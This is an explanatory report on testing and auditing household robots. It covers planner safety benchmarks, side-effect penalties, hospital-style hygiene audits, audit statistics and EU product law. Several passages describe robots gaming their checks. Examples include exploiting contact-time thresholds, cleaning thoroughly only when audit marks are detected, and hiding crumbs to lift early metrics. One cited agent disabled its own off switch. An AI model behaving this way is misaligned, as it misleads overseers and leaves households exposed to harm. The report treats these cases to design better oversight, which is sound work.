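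GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks it attempted, but only 33.8% safely, even though the prompt reminded it to consider hazards. It met 81.5% of the safety conditions that applied after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. A check of the final state is worst at detecting failures to meet the earlier conditions, because a later action can hide them.

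Asking the model to list the hazards before planning had a mixed effect. GPT-4o safely completed 33.8% of tasks either way, but its unsafe completions fell from 47.5% to 20%, which lowered its total completions to 53.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. Its safe completions rose from 42.5% to 52.5%, and its total completions fell only slightly.

When the researchers told GPT-4o exactly which conditions to meet, it completed 67.5% of tasks safely, so its main weakness was noticing hazards rather than dealing with them. Perception was part of the problem here too, since drawing boxes around the objects in the images increased the share of hazards that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified from 47.8% to 65.7%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may notice more.

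A safety prompt was less useful for the policies that control a robot's movements. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues gave one of these policies a long list of precautions. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of attempts with a violation fell by less than seven percentage points. The policy's training data probably didn't include such instructions.

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tested planners on 150 household tasks but checked safety only in the final state. One task is to make toast and put it on a plate, with the toaster switched off at the end. GPT-4.1 Mini did best with three rounds of replanning, guided by criticism from the stronger GPT-4.1. With this setup, it achieved 56% success and 39% safety on 100 of the tasks, including 30 harmful requests it should have avoided. On the other 50, it achieved 84% success and 78% safety.

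The small gap on those 50 tasks doesn't show that the planner was nearly as safe as it was successful, because *VESTABENCH* catches a toaster left on but would pass a robot that wiped the plate too late. A maker comparing two planners has to use the same safety check for both, or the planner given the weaker check may look safer.

### Measuring side effects that nobody listed

Nobody can write a rule for everything a robot might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general measure instead. They wanted a robot to walk around a vase that stood in its way, but still to break eggs when it made an omelette. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

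task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the robot has departed from the baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. In *relative reachability*, d is the average loss of access to other states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in S. R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the robot can ever reach s from x and 0 if it can't.

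Suppose the robot can stand in four places and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes eight states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all eight, since it could still break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only four, so d is 4/8, or 0.5. If walking through the vase saves time worth 2 points, the robot will go around it when β is above 4. With β at 10, breaking eggs would carry a 5-point penalty if it also put half of the states out of reach, so a robot that earned 50 points for an omelette would still make it.

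Krakovna and colleagues chose this measure partly because it distinguishes small amounts of damage from large ones, but this simple version does so only up to a point. In a room with many vases, breaking one gives a d of 0.5, breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing to d. A designer could give some states more weight, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest for other reasons, but would then have to decide which states matter.

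*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action a in state s by how much it changes the robot's ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could still collect for auxiliary goal i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing.

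Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase, keeping the floor clean and fetching the post, and each has a value of 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the values to 0, 8 and 10, so the penalty is 12. This is divided by the scale, 30, and multiplied by λ, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67, so the robot loses about 0.27 in reward. If it earns 1 for crossing the room and the shortcut adds only 0.1, it will walk around the vase.

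The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the household wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one test five were enough to stop a robot from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. A stuck crate or a broken vase interferes with many goals, so it is likely to affect even random ones.

### What should the robot's effects be compared with?

Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, small simulated grids with a few objects, and found that a badly chosen baseline can create new problems.

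| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room when the robot started | Takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The room if the robot had never acted | Saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | The room if the robot had skipped only its latest action | Ignores damage that would also have happened if it had stopped |

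Krakovna's and Turner's groups both preferred the stepwise baseline. With it, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well in all three environments where Krakovna's group compared baselines. In five tests by Turner's group, their full method got the best result in all five, an earlier form of relative reachability in three, and ordinary reinforcement learning in two. The full method had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, while a version without such a model disabled its own off switch.

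The stepwise baseline can miss side effects when stopping is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A robot carrying a pan of soup would have the same problem if switching it off made it drop the pan.

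The penalty can also block changes that people want. Attainable utility preservation counts increases in ability as well as decreases, so that a robot gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. A robot that clears a blocked hallway may therefore receive a penalty for making other goals easier. Much housework, such as cooking food and throwing out rubbish, is also irreversible. β or λ has to be low enough for the robot to throw out the rubbish but high enough to keep it from breaking the vase.

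*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original attainable utility method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often violations occur. The paper proposes adjusting λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A household robot could presumably do this only for outcomes that someone can observe.

Computation is another obstacle. Twenty objects with two possible conditions each give more than a million states, and exact relative reachability compares every pair of them. Attainable utility needs only one set of values per auxiliary goal, but the robot still has to learn those values. A simulator can make damage to objects easier to measure. *MANIGUARD* (2026) describes a benchmark, OopsieVerse, that uses the simulator's own damage signals to evaluate safety.

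Neither measure would do much to prevent contamination. If the robot's model of the kitchen doesn't distinguish a clean chopping board from a contaminated one, the penalty for using the dirty board is zero. Even if the model includes contamination, the simplest form of relative reachability penalises only what the robot can't undo. The robot could wash the board later, so the penalty stays at zero until somebody gets ill.

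### When people disagree about what the robot should do

Sometimes a test reports a failure because the household wanted something different from what the designer assumed. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives the example of a robot that finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crying beside it. If the robot comforts her first, a cleaning benchmark records a delay or a failure. Some households would prefer that the robot comfort her first, and doing so is neither gaming nor incompetence.

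Han and colleagues generated 8,707 household scenes of this kind, each with several possible actions that favour different values, and asked ten vision-language models used in robotics to choose among them. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and chose privacy less often. An owner who cares most about privacy might therefore find a robot that uses one of these models intrusive, even if it passes every safety test.

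The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When the instruction matched a model's usual choice, the model selected a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction conflicted with that choice, the model did so only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing at random. A model that always kept to its usual choice would have scored zero in the conflicting cases, so the instruction may have had some effect, but not enough to be useful.

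Most of these models were small (2 to 8 billion parameters), and other AI models produced most of the scenes and value labels. The problem seems fixable, since extra training on the dataset raised one model's accuracy in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. Makers should ask households about their priorities before treating a disagreement as a defect, and then test whether the robot follows those priorities.

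### What the tests can't represent

The table shows how each type of test would probably handle four kitchen failures. In each case the robot finishes its chore.

| Failure | Video critic | Rules over the whole execution | Side-effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase on the way | Likely to notice if the vase is in view | Notices if a rule covers the contact | Notices |
| Wipes a plate after putting food on it | May notice if the stain is visible | Notices | Misses it unless the model includes contaminated food |
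| Weakens a hinge by pulling too hard | May notice a rough movement | Notices only with a rule about force | Misses it unless the model includes wear |
| Wipes the worktop with a cloth used on raw chicken | Misses it if the video starts after the chicken | Notices if the contact record includes the chicken | Misses it unless the model includes contamination |

Combining the tests would cover more failures but wouldn't remove the limits they share. Replaying a robot's contact history can reveal that the cloth is dirty only if the record includes its contact with the chicken. The simulator in *IS-Bench* models changes that the robot causes but not the activities of people, so it can't show what happens when a child moves the plate halfway through the chore. Sinha and colleagues argue that listing every common-sense safety rule is infeasible. Like results from written scenarios about reward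 hacking, simulator results don't establish how often a failure would occur in a home.

A test also becomes less informative once a maker trains on it. Huang and colleagues suggest using their violation signals as rewards or constraints in training. This could make robots safer, but it would also reward them for exploiting gaps in the rules. Because the program ignores contacts of a second or less, a contaminated robot could learn to move a clean bowl with a series of short pushes, none of which would count as a violation even though the bowl would be contaminated.

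To detect gaming, a maker could train the robot on some of the rules and keep the others for testing. If violations of the training rules fell while violations of the reserved rules rose, that would suggest gaming. But both sets of rules would rely on the same record of contacts, so checking either set would miss contamination from any contact the simulator left out.

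## How can slow harm be detected once robots are in homes?

A maker can detect slow harm by directly checking a random sample of homes and comparing the results over time and between software versions. Most methods for doing this come from hospital hygiene, industrial quality control and online experiments. No maker of household robots appears to have published results from any of them, so any estimate of their accuracy in homes is extrapolated from hospital wards, canteens and websites.

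Waiting for complaints works badly because much of the harm is *diffuse*, made up of many small losses, spread over time or households, none of which looks like an incident. Suppose robots clean 10,000 homes every evening, and an update raises the share of bad cleanings from 5% to 6%. There will be 100 more bad cleanings every evening, but each household will have only about one more every hundred days.

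### Tests that don't rely on the robot's score

An *outcome audit* is a direct check of the intended outcome, made independently of the robot's own score. For hidden crumbs, someone can simply move the toaster. Hygiene is harder to check, and hospitals mainly use three tests:

- **Swab culture.** An auditor rubs a swab over a surface, spreads the sample on a plate of nutrients and counts the bacterial colonies after a day or two.
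- **ATP test.** The swab goes into a meter that measures light from a reaction with ATP, a molecule found in living cells and in many food residues. The result is available almost immediately.
- **Fluorescent mark.** The auditor dabs an invisible gel on a surface before cleaning and looks for it afterwards with an ultraviolet lamp. If the mark is gone, something wiped the surface.

If surfaces were marked with fluorescent gel before cleaning, a robot that cleans only where its owner looks would leave the marks everywhere else. But a cloth last used on raw chicken removes the gel as well as a clean one does, so detecting contamination from the cloth requires swabbing the surface. ATP tests can't identify the organism, as *Comparison between two methods of cleaning and disinfection of digital pulse oximeters* points out, so a high reading could come from *Salmonella* or from harmless food residue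 such as jam.

The quick tests are poor substitutes for culturing a sample. Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods*, checked 290 surfaces in 20 rooms of a Boston hospital after cleaners had prepared the rooms for new patients. They counted a surface as contaminated if more than five colonies grew from its sample.

| Test | Contaminated surfaces that failed (of 81) | Clean surfaces that failed (of 209) |
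|---|---|---|
| Looking | 42 | 83 |
| Fluorescent mark | 45 | 102 |
| ATP | 36 | 62 |

In the ATP test, 44% of the contaminated surfaces failed, as did 30% of the clean ones. That is not much better than a useless test, which would fail the same share of both groups. Toilet flush handles looked clean in 16 of 19 rooms but had the second-highest average colony count.

Some of these errors arise because the tests measure different things. A bed rail with tape residue may have few bacteria, but Snyder and colleagues argue that a failed ATP or fluorescent test still indicates inadequate cleaning. They also applied the fluorescent gel before the previous patient arrived, so daily cleaning could have removed it before the final cleaning.

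*Bioluminescence ATP Monitoring for the Routine Assessment of Food Contact Surface Cleanliness* compares ATP tests with bacterial counts for 400 samples from a canteen, which is closer to a home kitchen than a hospital is. The ATP test flagged 69 of the 76 samples with unacceptable counts, so it missed far less than in the hospital, but it also flagged 178 of the 324 acceptable samples.

The pass mark probably explains part of the difference. Snyder and colleagues used 250 light units, while *Assessing and upgrading the cleanliness of the emergency department* describes a limit of 45. Different meters may not share a scale, however. Niephaus, Parohl and colleagues (2024) note in *Can the adenosine triphosphate (ATP) bioluminescence assay be used as an indicator* that hospital cleaning is monitored without a uniform standard, both in Germany and internationally.

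The choice of test can greatly change the result. *Effectiveness of Surface Cleaning and Disinfection in a Brazilian Healthcare Facility* cites a study of an intensive care unit in which 20% of assessments failed by visual inspection, 80% by ATP testing and 16% by a culture for *Staphylococcus aureus*. A robot maker should choose the test and the pass mark before it collects results, because otherwise it could publish only the lowest failure rate.

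### Why the robot should not know about the audit

Hospital auditors often hide their checks from the cleaners. In *What are the microbial burden and potential pathogens on hospital surfaces*, researchers marked 15 frequently touched points and the floor in two randomly selected rooms a day, then came back 24 hours later. The cleaning staff didn't know which rooms had marks.

A robot maker has reasons to choose at random which homes and evenings to audit. Owners who complain have worse experiences than average, and owners who volunteer may have cleaner kitchens. Audits done only after software updates would miss faults that develop later, such as when a gripper pad wears out.

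The household has to know about the audit, but the robot should receive no sign of it, such as an entry in its calendar or a special operating mode. The fluorescent gel could also reveal the audit. According to *Multimodal environmental cleaning strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections*, some fluorescent products are more visible than others, and a robot's camera may detect marks that a person would miss. If thorough cleaning earned a higher reward in marked kitchens, a policy could learn to clean thoroughly only when it detected a mark.

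The maker should keep audit results out of the reward, because a policy rewarded for removing fluorescent gel from 15 spots can score just as well by dabbing at only those spots as by cleaning the whole room. Hospitals do give cleaners feedback from fluorescent marks, which improves cleaning and reduces infections. Unlike the policy, a cleaner who hears about a missed bed rail may become more careful everywhere.

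A small number of verified audit results can correct a faulty learned reward, so a maker could use some audits for training. It could reserve others, done on different surfaces and with a different test, only for measurement. It should not use the reserved audits to choose between software versions, because the chosen version's low failure rate would partly be luck.

Failure-First similarly recommends requiring agreement between independent measurements, and collecting human feedback in ways a robot can't predict. Its advice comes from imagined scenarios, so the hospital studies are better evidence for hiding audits.

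### How many audits a maker needs

To compare two software versions, a maker needs enough audits to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of audits in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives the comparison 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. It also limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally good. For a rise in failed audits from 5% to 10%, the formula gives

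7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0900) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

For a rise from 5% to 6%, it gives

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

So a maker with 10,000 homes, split evenly between two versions, could not reliably detect the smaller rise even by auditing every home once.

These figures apply to the share of failed audits. If audits are sometimes wrong, the failure rate rises less than real contamination does. With an ATP test as inaccurate as the one in the Boston hospital, an increase in contamination from 5% to 10% would raise the failure rate only from 30.4% to 31.1%. Detecting this increase would take about 61,000 audits per group instead of 430. With the accuracy found in the canteen, it would take about 12,000. If we treat culture results as correct, culturing is the better choice for this comparison unless it costs at least 28 times as much as an ATP test.

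Auditing the same homes repeatedly is convenient, but it adds less information than auditing different homes, because a kitchen with an awkward worktop may fail every time. With ten audits per home and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the maker would need 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as many audits. That is about 1,200 per group instead of 430, but only 120 households per group would have to agree to them.

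### Adding up small deviations

A comparison with a fixed sample size is slow if the maker has to wait for the last audit before looking at the results. Factories often use a *CUSUM chart*, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each result, the maker updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

Here z is how far the result is above its normal level, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. The maker investigates when the total passes a limit h.

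With an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 5, the chart takes about 17 results on average to detect an upward shift of half a standard deviation. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once every 140 results. Both figures are for results that are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

Single pass-or-fail audits don't follow a bell curve, and a change of half a standard deviation is large. It would raise the failure rate from 5% to about 16%. The maker can detect smaller changes by grouping audits. If it audits 100 random homes a week and normally finds five failures, the standard deviation is about 2.2 failures, and an increase of half that would raise the failure rate from 5% to about 6.1%.

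For example, four weeks with 6, 8, 5 and 9 failures would bring the total to 0.2, 1.3, 1.1 and 2.7 in turn. None of those weeks is alarming by itself, but if the next three have 7, 8 and 8 failures, the total reaches 5.6 and passes the limit. The chart would take an average of 17 weeks, or 1,700 audits, to detect the rise to 6.1%. That is far fewer than 8,150 audits per group, partly because the chart treats the normal rate of 5% as known and allows a false alarm every two or three years.

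This weekly chart combines all 10,000 homes. A separate chart for each home, using a numerical result such as the colony count on a suitable scale, would give a false alarm every 140 audits. Each round of 10,000 audits would then eventually produce about 70 false alarms, even if every robot was working normally. Raising the limit from 5 to 13 would reduce this to about one per round, but detecting a real shift would take about 49 audits, or four years at one audit a month.

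One chart for the whole fleet avoids these false alarms but can miss a fault that affects only thirty homes with a particular kind of worktop. A compromise is to group similar homes. Twenty charts, each covering homes with the same kind of kitchen or robot, would together give a false alarm about once every seven rounds.

Ten thousand homes would be a very large fleet today, since reported services reach a few hundred households. Fleets may soon grow. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that makers will ship around 82,000 humanoids this year for all uses, up from about 2,500 in 2024.

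### Homes that keep the old software

A chart can show that failures have increased but not why. Kitchens may get dirtier in summer, when children are at home and food spoils faster, whatever software the robot runs. The maker can separate the effect of a software update from the effect of the season by using *comparison homes*, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old software while the others update.

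To measure an update's effect, the maker can compare audits in homes that receive it with audits in homes that keep the old software. The maker has to choose the homes at random because owners who install updates early may differ from those who put them off. If failed audits rise from 5% to 8% in the updated homes and from 5% to 7% in the comparison homes, the update accounts for about one percentage point of the increase. If 1,000 of 10,000 homes keep the old software and each home has one audit, the maker can reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 7%.

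Comparing homes that run the new software with homes that keep the old version can reveal only differences between the two. If both versions reuse dirty cloths, both groups will have the same failure rate, and the maker will see the fault only by comparing them with a fixed standard or with kitchens that people clean. Homes with the old version must also receive urgent safety fixes, because it would be wrong to withhold them just to preserve the experiment.

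Keeping some homes on old software for a year may be impractical, so makers can instead *stagger* an update, sending it to randomly ordered groups at different times. Homes still waiting for the update serve as the comparison. The rollout has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. If five groups update two weeks apart, the last one updates in week eight, just as harm that takes eight weeks to appear shows up in the first group. No homes would be left on the old software for comparison, so the maker would have to wait longer between groups or hold one back.

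### Predicting the long term from the first month

Some outcomes take too long for any of these methods to measure, such as whether a family still uses the robot after a year. Online companies have the same problem. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests (2023)*, a study of experiments at Netflix, explains that short-term and long-term effects can differ because of novelty, user fatigue and clickbait.

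Athey and colleagues developed the *surrogate index*, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. A robot maker could use it as follows:

1. Take homes that it has already followed for a year, and fit a model that predicts from each home's first month whether the family will still use the robot at the end. The first-month data might include audits, interventions and the chores that owners request.
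2. Give new software to a random group of homes for a month.
3. Apply the model to the updated homes and the comparison homes, and compare the average predictions.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index (2026)* lists three assumptions behind the method. The two groups must not differ in hidden ways that affect the results. The first-month data must capture everything about the software that matters for the long-term outcome, a condition called *surrogacy*. And the relation between the first-month data and the full-year outcome must be the same in the old homes and the new ones.

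The index can work well when these assumptions hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes (2020)* compared the index's estimates with customers' actual revenue over 18 months and found the two indistinguishable after the first month. Choosing actions to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. The Netflix study concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, faster testing with an index was worth the loss of reliability. Neither study involved robots that could hide their mistakes.

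Optimising the index can break the assumptions. Suppose that in past homes, 90% of owners who still assigned kitchen chores after a month kept the robot for a year, compared with 50% of other owners. With the old software, 80% of owners still assign these chores after a month, so the index predicts that

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 50% = 82%

will keep the robot. A new version hides crumbs more effectively. Owners are pleased at first, and 85% still assign kitchen chores after a month, which raises the prediction to 84%. But some of them find ants in the fourth month, and only 80% of the owners who assigned kitchen chores keep the robot. The real figure is

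0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 50% = 75.5%

The index predicted an improvement of 2 points, but the result was a decline of 6.5. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices (2024)* gives the example of short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls. It shows that hidden factors affecting both short-term and long-term outcomes can cause the reversal even without gaming.

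The danger increases when a company uses the index to decide which software to ship. *Evaluating for the long term (2026)*, a study of industry practice, describes companies that use one overall measure, often built from surrogates, to decide whether a change has succeeded. A robot maker that did this would keep every version with a high index, whether it had improved the cleaning or only the first month's figures. To tell these apart, the maker would have to follow a random sample of homes for the full year after each major update and compare the real outcomes with the predictions. It could then drop any measure that no longer predicted the outcomes.

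### Privacy and consent

An audit can reveal a lot about a family. A swab might show that a kitchen is dirty, and a log of what the robot touched might show who takes medicine, who has an allergy and when the house is empty. Households should therefore consent in advance to the kinds of checks, their frequency and who may enter. Owners can't consent for everyone, since an audit can also reveal information about lodgers, carers and guests.

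Consent also affects the statistics. If only 40% of the selected households accept, and families with messy kitchens refuse more often, the failure rate will look too low. A comparison between two software versions is still valid for the families who take part if the maker assigns the versions at random after those families agree.

The maker needs to know how often each software version fails, but it rarely needs to know in which homes. An independent auditor could keep the addresses and individual results, send the maker totals for groups of homes, and identify a home only if it needed an urgent warning. This would also make it harder for the maker to leave out inconvenient audits. Totals for a small group can still reveal a family's identity, for instance if only one home in a town has both a certain robot and someone with a peanut allergy.

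It is difficult to decide how long to keep the records. If the maker deletes a contact log after a day, nobody can use it to explain an illness that starts three days later, but a permanent log exposes the family indefinitely. One possible model is EU product safety law, which allows a manufacturer's register of complaints about dangerous products to contain only the personal data needed for the investigation, and for at most five years, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of economic operators*.

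### What EU law requires, and from when

EU law imposes no general duty to audit the homes where a robot works. Four laws could apply to a home robot, but the relevant rules in three of them have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Relevant date | Effect on a robot sold for housework |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | In effect since 13 December 2024 | The maker must report dangerous products and accidents |
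| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | The maker must pay for certain damage, even if it was not at fault |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Probably none |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk products | From 2 August 2028 | Monitoring after sale, if the robot's AI counts as high-risk |

**Product safety.** The EU's product safety regulation covers products placed on the market from 13 December 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*. Companies report through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU*. A company cannot report an accident it does not know about. Other EU rules, such as those for radio equipment, already cover many risks of a connected robot. According to the lawmakers' explanation in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346*, the regulation's accident and recall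 rules should still apply to such products, and its general safety requirement should fill any gaps.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), applies from 20 January 2027, according to an official EU notice. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery law defines household appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and lists vacuum cleaners as an example. A robot sold to families for housework would probably fit that definition. A robot that a cleaning company brings to the home might still fall under the regulation, because the guide doesn't exclude appliances for commercial use. The status of a humanoid that also mows the lawn is unclear too, since electrical gardening equipment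 counts as machinery.

The European Commission plans to publish a new guide before the end of 2026, but by October it had released only draft chapters, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The guide won't be binding. The Commission has little information about accidents at home. Its study of machinery accidents focuses on workplaces because the data in the European Injury Database were incompatible with its other sources, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

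The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Amendments that took effect in July postponed these duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Under the same amendments, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commission can add AI safety requirements under machinery law.

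The amended EU text sets two conditions for a home robot outside machinery law. The AI must be a safety component, and the product must fall under listed EU legislation and require an outside conformity assessment. AI used only for performance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health. A policy that decides how to carry a knife might therefore qualify, but it is less clear whether one that decides when to change a cloth would.

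**Liability.** EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new liability rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive lets people claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to personal property or data, without proving that the maker was careless. A scratched worktop or a case of *Salmonella* could therefore qualify, but an owner's loss of trust or evenings spent redoing the robot's work would not. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

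The rules account for changes in robots after sale. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a maker that controls the software remains liable for defects caused by an update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. This liability also applies to robots in comparison homes, which gives the maker another reason to send them safety fixes.

A family would still have to prove that the robot was defective and caused the illness. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as contact logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused the illness, when the claim is likely to be true but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker may dispute any of these presumptions. These rules could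 help a family that already suspects the robot, but a maker's audits and logs could also become evidence against it, so a company might record less.

The EU withdrew its proposal for separate AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were still divided in late October over whether to bring such rules back.
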